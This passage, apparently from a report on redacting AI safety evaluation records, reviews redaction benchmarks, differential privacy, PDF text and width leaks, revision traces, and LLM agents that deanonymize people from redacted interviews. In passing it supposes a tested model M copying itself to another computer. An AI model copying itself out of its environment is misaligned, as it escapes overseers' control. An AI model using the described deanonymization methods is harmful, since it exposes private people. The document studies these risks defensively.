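Editors have to find sensitive passages before they can change them, and a single evaluation may produce thousands of pages. The oldest tools search for forbidden terms from a list or for patterns, such as the digits of a telephone number. These tools need little computing power and are predictable, but they miss any wording that their designers didn't foresee. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* gives the example of an identity number whose owner writes some of the digits as words.

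Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested pattern-based redaction on summaries. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations, planted traceable strings such as fake email addresses in many of them, sorted the conversations by topic into 54 groups, and produced a short summary of each group. When the summaries quoted sample conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then withheld the summary of any group with fewer than 25 conversations and removed all text that matched a pattern. None of the 32 remaining summaries contained a planted string.

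That result makes the method look better than it is, because the patterns included the form of the planted strings. Mehta also applied both safeguards together, so their separate effects are unknown. Mehta acknowledges that patterns miss descriptions that identify someone without naming them, and recommends that a person review the summaries of high-risk groups.

*Entity recognisers* are programs trained on labelled examples to mark names, places, organisations and similar items. Unlike a word list, they can recognise a name that was not in those examples. They are weaker at judging whether an item is sensitive. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plot of land's dimensions, which may be sensitive only if the document also gives the plot's location or refers to a contract.

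The newest approach is to give a language model the written policy and have it find any text that violates the policy. The model can detect a secret even when the wording is unfamiliar, and the holder can change the policy without training a new program. Older tools can still do better on a narrow task. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) compared one entity recogniser against 15 sanitisers based on language models. The task was to hide which entertainment franchise a comment was about. On nine comments, the recogniser scored 0 on a privacy measure where lower is better, and the best language model scored 0.04. But a person had chosen the concepts for the recogniser to remove, and its score worsened to 0.18 on the full set of 49 comments.

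Hazardous content is harder to find than names because a dangerous method may contain no dangerous word. If the secret were a restaurant's sauce recipe, one log entry might mention buying a common spice, another an oven temperature, a third a 20-minute wait, and a fourth adding vinegar before the mixture cools. Any cookbook contains each of these facts, and only their combination and order are secret. A program that checks one sentence at a time would pass all four. If an editor removes one step, a good cook may guess it, but if she removes all four, a reviewer can no longer see that the model planned the whole recipe correctly, which may be the ability the test was meant to measure.

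Finding such a sequence also takes knowledge that isn't in the text. A general editor may not notice that four routine laboratory steps belong together, and the specialist who would notice may be one of the few people with clearance. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) notes that even in ordinary documents, human annotators often find it unclear which part of a text is sensitive.

### How well language models follow a policy

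*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) is the most detailed test of policy-based redaction. It contains 514 texts by human writers: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 government emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays. These are paired with 187 security policies, which range in breadth from keeping instructors' names confidential to protecting all strategic business information.

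Jeon and colleagues then broke the texts down into 8,053 *propositions*, the smallest facts that a reader could infer. For instance, if a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, one proposition might be that the writer works there. A language model drafted the propositions and policies and marked which propositions broke which policy. Two people, one an author of the paper, corrected the drafts and settled disagreements by discussion.

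After a system redacts a text, another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the result and judges whether each proposition can still be inferred. The *security* score is the share of sensitive propositions that a reader can no longer infer, and the *utility* score is the share of harmless ones that a reader still can. This tests the policy more directly than counting covered words, because a redaction fails if a reader can still infer the secret from a hint.

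Jeon and colleagues compared three strategies. In *masking*, the model covers words and phrases that violate the policy. In *adversarial redaction*, it first lists all the sensitive details it can find in the text, then rewrites the text to replace them with general terms. The third strategy repeats this process on the model's own output.

| Model | Security: masking | Security: one rewrite | Security: two rewrites | Utility: masking | Utility: one rewrite | Utility: two rewrites |
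|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 41.8 | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 | 68.2 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9 | 56.2 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 | 76.8 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
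| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.2 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 35.9 | 52.2 | 60.2 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 38.5 | 51.9 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 71.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.1 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 64.2 |

Whichever model did the masking, about half or more of the sensitive facts could still be inferred. Rewriting removed more sensitive facts than masking did, but also more harmless ones. The run with the highest security score, 80.9 per cent, lost over 60 per cent of the harmless facts. Extra rounds of rewriting can compensate for a weaker model. GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better after seven rewrites than GPT-5 did after two. But extra rounds did not help GPT-4.1 nano, whose security score fell on the second round.

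Jeon and colleagues also redacted the texts by hand. One of their versions removed 62.8 per cent of the sensitive facts and kept 85.2 per cent of the others. The only model that kept as many of the other facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with masking, removed 35.9 per cent of the sensitive ones. The researchers had an advantage because they had built the test, but the gap suggests that much of the loss of useful information comes from clumsy editing rather than from an unavoidable conflict between removing sensitive facts and keeping useful ones.

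One Enron email shows what the utility score means in practice. A manager recommends an employee for an award because she worked seven days a week for about two months and was often at her desk before 4 a.m. GPT-4.1 mini's first rewrite dropped both facts and praised her "exceptional dedication", a phrase the manager never used. This would be a serious fault in a safety record, because the rewrite keeps the conclusion without the evidence for it. In a separate check on GPT-4.1's rewrites, Jeon and colleagues found that 3.36 per cent of the propositions had no support in the original.

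The absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5 judged the texts that GPT-4.1 had masked, the security score rose from 36.4 to 86.6 and utility fell from 82.0 to 36.8, because GPT-5 was much less willing to call a fact inferable. Jeon and colleagues defend their choice of judge on the grounds that it missed only 1.45 per cent of facts in the original texts and wrongly found only 2.62 per cent after they had removed the supporting evidence. But those tests used fairly clear cases, and judges differ on partly redacted text. The three strategies ranked in the same order under every judge, so their ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of the texts was an AI evaluation log or a laboratory protocol.

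Arunagiri and colleagues, at the IT company Mphasis, tried to make automatic redaction easier to audit. A user writes a rule in ordinary language, such as one protecting the agreed terms of a contract. A small language model, Microsoft's Phi 3.5, applies the rule to a document and adds a note to each redaction explaining what was removed and which rule required it. The researchers trained the model on artificial documents that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written and redacted. Many of these contained nothing sensitive, so that the small model would learn to leave harmless text alone.

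In a test by Arunagiri and colleagues, the model redacted over 95 per cent of what human annotators had marked as sensitive. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guess the missing text, it recovered less than a tenth of the removed words. They built the test set themselves and don't give its size. Their recovery measure counts only exact matches, so an attacker who worked out the secret but phrased it differently would score nothing. A later section covers such attacks. Even if the 95 per cent rate held for a log with 200 sensitive passages, up to 10 of them could remain.

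The 95 per cent isn't comparable with RedacBench's lower figures, because it measures how many marked words the model covered rather than what a reader can still infer. The system also processes a document in separate chunks, which is risky when harm comes from a sequence. In a similar test, Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano redact each part of a text before seeing the next. The security score fell from 64.1 to 55.2, because some passages are sensitive only in light of later ones.

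The explanations may be the most useful part of the system for the person who approves a release. She can read a reason and the relevant rule beside each cut instead of comparing two long documents. But the explanations only cover cuts that the model made, so she still has to look for secrets that it missed. They can also leak sensitive information. For example, the note "Removed because it names the only organism that survives Step 3" would reveal to an outside reviewer that only one organism survives that step.

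### Guarantees for released counts

None of these methods comes with a proof that the secret is safe. Mathematicians have found such proofs for counts and other statistics, which need protection because even a total can expose an individual. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, imagines an employer who can see how many staff are receiving prenatal care. If the number rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer learns that she is pregnant.

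*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise, so that the output is almost as likely with any one record as without it. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the formal definition. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in at most one record, let K be the randomised method that produces the output, and let S be any set of possible outputs. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

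Pr[K(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) in S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits the *privacy loss*. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a single record, whatever else they already know.

Suppose M opened the answers file on 12 questions, and Company A wants to publish that count without revealing whether question 17 was included. Adding or removing one record changes the count by at most 1, so Company A can achieve ε = 0.5 by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare, with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. The standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8, so the published figure might be 10 or 15. Seeing that figure can multiply a reader's odds that question 17 was included by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so a reader who began with even odds could end up at most 62 per cent sure.

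If Company A publishes ten such figures about the same 40 questions, each with fresh noise, the losses add up to ε = 5. Since e^5 is about 148, the guarantee now allows the reader to become 99.3 per cent sure. To keep the total at 0.5, Company A would have to give each release an ε of 0.05. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 28 on a count that can't exceed 40, which would make the figures useless.

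Steinke proves that this simple addition can't be improved in the worst case. A holder who accepts a tiny probability that the guarantee fails can get a better bound. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) explains that when each count covers different records, the total loss is the largest single loss. Company A could therefore publish a figure for each month's new tests with much less total privacy loss than if it kept updating one running total.

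*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to text, summarising chatbot conversations with a formal privacy guarantee. The system sorts conversations into groups with a noisy procedure, adds noise to the group sizes, and skips groups that appear too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each summary from the most frequent keywords alone. The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from grouping conversations, measuring group sizes and counting keywords.

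An earlier system, Anthropic's Clio, instead tells a language model to leave out private details, releases only large groups, and has a model check the result. Liu and colleagues object that this protection depends on how the model behaves. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), one record can change a group's summary to any extent if no noise is added.

But a reviewer of safety evidence may need to see the effect of a single record. If M had copied itself to another computer in one transcript out of 10,000, a differentially private summary would, by design, look almost the same with or without that transcript. The method is suited to measuring how often common events happen, but is a poor way to report a rare and alarming one.

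The guarantee is also easy to oversell. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. The agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help buyers judge such claims.

More importantly for hazardous content, differential privacy protects one record's contribution, not the facts that many records share. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her whether or not she took part, and differential privacy is not meant to hide it, because the purpose of the study is to learn such things. If 12 transcripts contain the claim that Cause Z kills Organism X, 11 still contain it after one is removed. Company A could add noise to the count and publish "about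 14 transcripts list Cause Z as lethal to Organism X". The noise would hide whether question 17's transcript was among them, but every reader would learn about Cause Z.

Differential privacy also protects groups of records, but the protection weakens quickly as the group grows. With ε = 0.5 for one record, the limit for 12 records together is 12 × 0.5 = 6, and e^6 is about 403. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that a secret isn't less sensitive because more people share it, and that the guarantee should ideally apply to each secret rather than each record. But someone would then have to specify where every secret begins and ends, and differential privacy was attractive largely because it avoided that task.

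## What the file and the redaction marks give away

An editor can remove the right words from an electronic record and still give them away. Copies of a removed word may survive elsewhere in the file, the size of the gap can hint at what was there, and the mark over the gap may carry a label. Even a refusal to answer a question can be informative.

### Text under the box

A PDF, the usual format for published reports, stores text and drawings separately. If an editor draws a black box over a name, the page looks redacted, but the name is still in the file, and a reader can copy it and paste it elsewhere. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that readers were recovering blacked-out passages this way from the US Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*, a double click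 was enough to reveal some of the hidden text.

In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) measured how common this failure is. They searched an archive of about 10 million US court documents and found 6,541 names that anyone could copy from under a box, in 710 documents. They also tested 11 redaction tools that they found through a web search. Two left the text in place, though both have since been fixed.

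Files also contain *metadata*, information that software stores about a file, such as its author and the program that made it. Word-processing documents may keep comments and tracked changes, with the deleted words still legible. Some cropped images still contain the part that someone cropped out.

Redaction is especially likely to leave copies behind in logs of AI agents, because software passes the same string of characters from place to place. In question 17, the organism's name appears in the question, in M's search, and in a file name that the search tool returns. If the file fails to open at first, the error message repeats the file name. M may mention the name in its chain of thought, and the scorer may quote it in a note. Many logs also store the whole conversation again at every step, because the software resends it to the model each time the model acts.

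Suppose the name occurs seven times in each question's log, and an editor catches each occurrence 99 per cent of the time. She has a 93 per cent chance of catching all seven in one log. Across 40 such logs, with 280 occurrences, her chance of catching every one is 6 per cent. A search program finds every exact copy but misses variants, such as "organism_x.txt" or a name cut off halfway.

The safest remedy is to start with an empty file and copy in only the approved passages and fields, instead of deleting things from the old file. For Word documents, the US National Security Agency similarly advises overwriting the sensitive words with meaningless ones before making the PDF. Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure method.

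A rebuilt log may lack the timestamps and structure that the reviewer's analysis software needs, and she can't easily confirm that it matches what the test produced. It also leaves out any field that nobody thought to approve, and that field may hold evidence she needs. In question 17, for example, the evidence of the fault was in a file name.

### Language models that mention what they removed

If Company A uses a language model for the editing, the model may remove a secret and then mention it while explaining the change. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, call such a statement a *revision trace*. In their opening example, a model deletes a password from a file and adds a comment that quotes the password.

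They first looked for traces in three public collections of chatbot conversations. Of 26,753 replies to a request for a revision, 2,363 (8.8 per cent) contained a trace. In the largest collection, the rate was 36.8 per cent when the user withdrew an item and 5.4 per cent when the user replaced one. One developer pasted a whole conversation, including a harmless trace, into the public history of a software project.

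These conversations don't show how much a stranger could recover, so Zhang and colleagues built a controlled test with 100 tasks. Each task asked a model to write something for an outside recipient, such as a message, a research brief or a summary that had to follow a disclosure policy. The user asked the model to include an item, then wrote, "Actually, don't mention that one." Each task had two versions, one with the source material in the conversation and one in which the model worked as an agent and looked the material up in files. The researchers ran six models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then gave only the finished text to another model and asked it what was missing.

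In the conversation version, 56.9 per cent of the texts contained a trace, and the reading model recovered the withdrawn item from 13.7 per cent. The agents' figures were similar, at 50.3 and 13.4 per cent. Recovery depended on how specific the trace was. In one task, the user withdrew a relative's medical appointment from a schedule. GLM-5.2 told the recipient that it would "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out", which revealed the appointment. GPT-5.5 said only that it would leave "that" off the schedule, and the reading model couldn't name the item.

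The traces seem to have caused the recoveries. The reading model recovered the item from 303 of 1,239 texts. That number fell to 24 when the researchers deleted the sentence with the trace, but only to 293 when they deleted an unrelated sentence of similar length. The model also recovered items more often when the user had requested the item and then withdrawn the request (14.7 per cent of texts) than when the user excluded it in the last message without ever having asked for it (5.9 per cent).

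The trace rates are less certain. The automatic detector flagged 24.5 per cent of replies even when the user had given no instruction about the item, so it counted some statements unrelated to a withdrawal.

The summaries written under a disclosure policy are the closest match to redacted safety evidence. The detector found traces in the body of 45.4 per cent of the agents' summaries, though human annotators rejected many of these. In one summary, an entry headed "Omitted" quoted the forbidden sentence beside the policy against including it. A careful human editor might make the same mistake in a redaction log.

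In most other tasks, the traces were in the model's remarks before or after the document, so a holder can remove many of them by not sending those remarks to the recipient. Telling the model to return only the document, without notes, cut the trace rate from 59.7 to 27.5 per cent. Having the model put the document in a labelled field, then sending the recipient only that field, worked better. In conversations, this cut the trace rate to 2.4 per cent and recovery to 0.1 per cent, but 17.8 per cent of requests then produced no usable document, mostly because DeepSeek-V4-Pro often failed to fill in the field correctly.

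Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that deletes any sentence it flags as a trace. It cut recovery to 1.3 per cent in conversations and 3.1 per cent for agents, and the texts kept nearly all their required content. The filter relied on a list of names for the withdrawn item, which Company A could supply for an organism but would struggle to write for a dangerous sequence of ordinary steps.

### Measuring a leak in bits

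Even after the last copy and the last trace are gone, a gap has a size, and a reader can use the size to rule out candidates. To say how much this matters, a holder needs a unit for leakage. Information theorists measure uncertainty in *bits*. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and N equally likely possibilities carry log₂ N bits. Leakage is the fall in uncertainty about the removed item:

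leakage = uncertainty before seeing the record − uncertainty after seeing it

Suppose Organism X could be any of 64 organisms, all equally likely. The reader starts with 6 bits of uncertainty, since 2⁶ = 64. Only eight of the names fit the width of the black box, so the width leaks 3 bits. The box is labeled "soil organism", and only two of the eight live in soil, so the label leaks another 2 bits. The reader now has 5 of the original 6 bits, with 1 bit of uncertainty left.

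If 16 of the original 64 organisms live in soil, the label alone would have left 16 candidates, and the width alone left eight. An editor who checked each clue separately might have approved both. The last bit of uncertainty may also give little protection, because someone who can test both remaining organisms doesn't need to guess.

Candidates are rarely equally likely. If each has probability p, the uncertainty is −Σ p log₂ p, and the leakage becomes an average, called *mutual information*, over all the items the editor might have removed. This average can hide cases where much more leaks. In the version of Times New Roman that Word uses, the letters i, j, l and t all have the same width, but no other lower-case letter is as wide as m. If an editor covers one random lower-case letter, its width leaks 2.2 of the 4.7 bits on average, but if the letter is m, its width leaks all 4.7.

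### Letter positions in PDFs

Bland and colleagues used this measure to find out how much PDFs reveal after an editor has properly deleted the text. Most redaction tools leave a gap exactly as wide as the missing word, so that the rest of the line stays in place. Microsoft Word adds a subtler clue when it saves a page as a PDF. It shifts some letters by distances too small to see, to correct for rounding errors that build up from left to right along the line. The shifts after a redacted word therefore depend partly on its letters, and several popular tools leave those shifts untouched.

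The researchers simulated redacting American surnames in newspaper text. Some surnames are much more common than others, so a reader starts with 13.1 bits of uncertainty, rather than the 17.2 bits there would be if all 151,671 names were equally likely.

| Font and PDF | Bits leaked, out of 13.1 | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Courier (all letters equally wide) | 2.7 | Not reported |
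| Times New Roman, width only | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, saved from Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, width only | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, saved from Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

The attack was less successful on real documents. It identified a single possible name for only three of 711 redacted names in files released under the US Freedom of Information Act. When it found any match, it typically left hundreds of possible names. It found no match for 382 of the names, because it can only test names on a list the attacker supplies. The attack is much more powerful when that list is short. In another archive, the researchers tested a list of 509 candidates against nine redacted words for nationalities, and only one candidate fitted in five of the nine cases.

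Readers of an evaluation record may already know that a gap contains one of a few dozen organisms, companies or models, so they might identify the missing name by testing which ones fit the gap's width. Numbers are safer because digits nearly always have the same width, and long passages are safer still because they have too many possible wordings to test.

Ordinary checks can miss this kind of leak. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality of Adobe Acrobat Pro DC 2017* (2021) used free tools to look for recoverable information in redacted files. In a preprint, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) object that the study ignored letter positions and wrongly concluded that Acrobat leaked nothing. Turning each page into an image helps only partly. In a small test on names, it reduced the leakage from about 11 bits to about 8. Images are also harder to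 search.

### Lengths, counts and timings in logs

A plain-text log has no letter positions, but it often records the length of a missing passage. Many logs record how many *tokens* (words or parts of words) a model wrote at each step. If Company A hides M's reply but leaves the count at three tokens, a reader can run each candidate through the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and discard those with a different count. Timings give a rougher estimate, since a longer reply usually takes longer to write. Other fields can reveal the exact number of characters. For instance, a scorer's note that the answer matched "at characters 112 to 118" shows that the answer has seven characters.

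The Courier result gives some idea of the scale, because a gap in that font reveals only the number of letters. That number provided 2.7 bits of information about a surname. For a list of 566 country names, treated as equally likely, it provided 5.0 of the 9.1 bits needed to identify the name, which is like cutting the list to about 17 names. No comparable measurement exists here for token counts or timings.

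Fixed-size marks hide how much text was removed. The editor uses the same mark whether it replaces a word or a page, and deletes or rounds any accompanying counts. The 2022 preprint recommends this for PDFs, along with removing the tiny shifts in text position. The result looks worse, and in some legal settings an editor is not allowed to move any text outside the redaction.

The bigger loss for a safety reviewer is that she can't tell whether a redaction removed one word or a whole procedure. Token counts can also show that a model barely attempted a task or reached its token limit, which matters when the developer claims the model lacks an ability. Company A might compromise by publishing only a total for each run, but if the counts for all the other steps are visible, anyone can find the redacted step's count by subtraction.

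### Placeholders and multiple versions

Numbered placeholders let the reviewer of question 17 see that M's reply matched the answers file. They also let an adversary combine clues from every passage with the same number. Suppose ORGANISM-1 also appears in question 23, and the clues in each question alone narrow the 64 candidates to 16. If the two sets of clues are independent, about four candidates will fit both. If the name is revealed once, the reader can fill it in wherever ORGANISM-1 appears.

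The animal codenames in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) work like stable placeholders. An outsider who collects many remarks about "playful-panda" may eventually recognise the model, though a single remark reveals little. Company A could reduce this risk by renumbering its placeholders for each question. The reviewer could still compare M's reply with the file, but she could no longer tell whether M failed on the same organism throughout the test.

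A tiered release also adds risk because it produces several versions of one record. One editor might hide the organism and show the medium in the public version, while another does the reverse in the version for universities. Anyone with both versions could then read both details. This happened with the Epstein files, where Associated Press reporters repeatedly found a name redacted in one document and exposed in another version of the same file. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, said that failures to redact victims' names affected about 0.001 per cent of the material. That percentage is a poor measure of the harm, because a single exposed copy undoes every other redaction of the same name.

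To prevent this, a holder can keep one register of removed items for all versions. The register lists each item once, with the tiers that may see it, and a colleague or program checks every new version against it before release. Because the register contains all the secrets, it needs a label at least as high as the most sensitive of them, which may leave few editors cleared to use it. It also can't protect an item that an earlier version has already exposed.

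### Information by exclusion

People can reveal a secret by denying everything around it. METR's policy warns staff against this, as in the earlier example of the journalist and the three companies. It also warns them against sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. When someone with access to unreleased models makes such a claim, it may disclose what those models can't do. Staff may still make specific comments that rest on public information.

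The standard countermeasure is to refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. Americans call this a *Glomar response*, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA refused to say whether any existed.

Refusing to answer protects a secret only if people also refuse when they have nothing to hide. Suppose an evaluator is secretly testing models from a quarter of the companies that journalists ask about. If it refuses every question, a journalist learns nothing from a refusal, and the chance that the company is a client stays at 25 per cent. If it says "no" whenever that is true, a refusal means yes. If its staff say "no" only half the time when that is true, then out of 100 questions they refuse all 25 about real clients and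 about 37 of the other 75, so a refusal means a 40 per cent chance that the company is a client.

Uniform refusal rules out honest reassurance. An evaluator can't dispel a false rumour that it found a dangerous flaw, and the public can't tell a routine refusal from a cover-up. The AI company Conjecture takes a softer approach in its *Information Hazard Policy*. Ideally, nobody without a need to know should learn how many secret projects exist. But if someone asks directly, staff should say that they follow a policy of hiding some things, and explain why. They may also admit to working on secret projects. This is more honest than a blanket refusal, although a persistent outsider could ask every employee and estimate how much of the company's work is secret.

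### Labels that help both sides

A label on each redaction is useful to an honest reviewer. If a gap is marked "commercial" in the middle of a biological result, she can ask why. If it is marked "organism name", she can usually carry on. But the same labels help an adversary choose which gaps to attack, and a rival company can see where to look for trade secrets. With plain marks and no reasons, neither learns much, but an editor can then hide an embarrassing result as easily as a dangerous one. (A later section covers rules that require stated reasons.)

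A holder can limit what labels reveal by choosing them from a short fixed list instead of writing free-text explanations, which have no such limit. A label that gives one of four reasons, such as hazardous, security, commercial or personal, can reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per gap on average. Adding one of three length bands, such as "word", "sentence" or "longer", can reveal at most another 1.6 bits.

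Whether 3.6 bits is too much to reveal depends on what the editor removed. Losing 3.6 of the 6 bits that protect Organism X could leave a reader with the equivalent of about five candidates. The same loss would hardly matter for a 600-word procedure, because there are so many possible procedures. The placeholders in the STREAM standard, which give the kind and rough length of the missing text, therefore suit long protocols better than single names. But even a long passage needs a plainer mark if its category is secret, for example if the label would reveal that a company's log contains nuclear weapons data.

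Company A could also put plain marks in the public version and give the reasons and true lengths only to a cleared reviewer, who could then tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states, for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Because the statement covers the four companies together, it doesn't reveal which of them asked for redactions or how many, but readers also can't judge any one company's redactions for themselves.

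## Working out removed content from what remains

Even if Company A rebuilds the file for question 17 properly, with no stray copies and with marks of a single size, readers can still use the meaning of the remaining sentences. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at a junction on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no place, so an editor working from a list of city names would have left it unchanged. But drivers use this manoeuvre particularly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 worked out that the writer came from there.

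### How a reader fills a gap

The surviving text rules out some candidates, general knowledge ranks the rest, and an outside source may then confirm one. Bayes' rule describes how each clue should change a reader's beliefs. If H is a candidate and E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is how likely the candidate seemed beforehand, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if that candidate were correct. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 100 per cent.

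Suppose Organism X must be one of four invented organisms, and the released text mentions a two-week wait for the culture to grow.

| Candidate | Before reading | Chance of this text if correct | Product | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism P | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Organism Q | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 16.7% |
| Organism R | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 66.7% |
| Organism S | 10% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 16.7% |

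P was the best guess at first, but it grows overnight, so the growing time given in the text rules it out. The odds are now two to one in favour of R. The reader then finds that the biologist who wrote the question once published a paper on R. If such a paper is ten times as likely to exist when R is the answer as when it isn't, the odds rise to 20 to one, a probability of about 95 per cent. The editor hid the name but left in the growing time, which looked like an ordinary laboratory detail.

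### Language models that identify people

Staab and colleagues tested how well language models draw such inferences, using 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. They labelled the profiles by hand for eight attributes, including location, age and income, then had nine models guess the attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 per cent of the time, and it worked 240 times as fast as human labellers at about a hundredth of the cost. The labels were the researchers' judgements, so some may be wrong.

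The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which removed the places, ages, dates and organisations it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86 to 55 per cent. The anonymiser cut accuracy by 41 percentage points for the attributes that humans had found easiest to infer, and by 14 points for those of medium difficulty. It worked much better when the writer had stated the attribute outright than when the writer had only implied it.

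Models that can search the web can also look for confirmation. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 interviews with scientists who discussed published work and had an agent search for the publications. The agent found six of them. Some were theses, which have a single author, so they identify the interviewee. Li rejected a seventh match because the project appeared to still be under review.

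Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people, but two of the matches contradicted the transcript. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, then searched all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced a confident candidate for 124, although 60 of these pointed to the dataset rather than a person. They repeated the promising searches and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs.

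| Study | Interviews tried | Matches accepted | Matches rejected on checking | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 6 | 1 | Under $0.50 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 | 2 | $1–4 |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 43 | Not comparable | Not reported |

About a quarter of the scientists who described past work were identifiable, compared with 3.4 per cent of all interviewees. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, because the dataset contains no true names. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it considered the redaction a courtesy rather than a safeguard.

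To count errors reliably, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 226 users correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly.

The researchers also built a system for searching many accounts at once. One model extracts identifying details from each person's posts, a search program finds the most similar profiles, and a second model picks the best match. The system accepts the match only if its confidence score is high enough. The researchers used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of accepted matches were right, the system found 45.1 per cent of the accounts.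 An older statistical method found 0.1 per cent.

Every person in that test had an account to find, which a real attacker can't assume. Let π be the share of people who have a match, t the share of those whom the system identifies correctly, and m the share of those whom it matches wrongly. Let f be the share of people *without* a match for whom it names someone anyway. Lermen and colleagues give the share of answers that are right as

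precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)f)

With invented rates of t = 50 per cent and m = f = 2 per cent, 96 per cent of the answers are right if everyone has a match, but only 20 per cent are right if one person in 100 does. An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. In a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision if only one person in 10,000 had one. This estimate is shaky because it requires f to be about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 people without a match.

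Wen and Li's main test uses 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had used their own name on Reddit. Human judges could not distinguish a sample of them from real interviews. The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28 per cent without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training, so blocking web access doesn't remove the risk. For the six strongest configurations, keeping only the confident answers raised precision from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent.

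Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest. On average, confident answers named 51 per cent of the professors and 6 per cent of the actors. Wen and Li attribute this to professors' public records of affiliations and publications. The people who write and grade safety tests often have similar records, so a question writer's field, type of employer and one past project could be enough to identify her.

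Wen and Li then tried to protect 143 transcripts that at least one model had identified. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 configurations.

| Change to the transcript | Characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask these items, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Redact passages like those that helped earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
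| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

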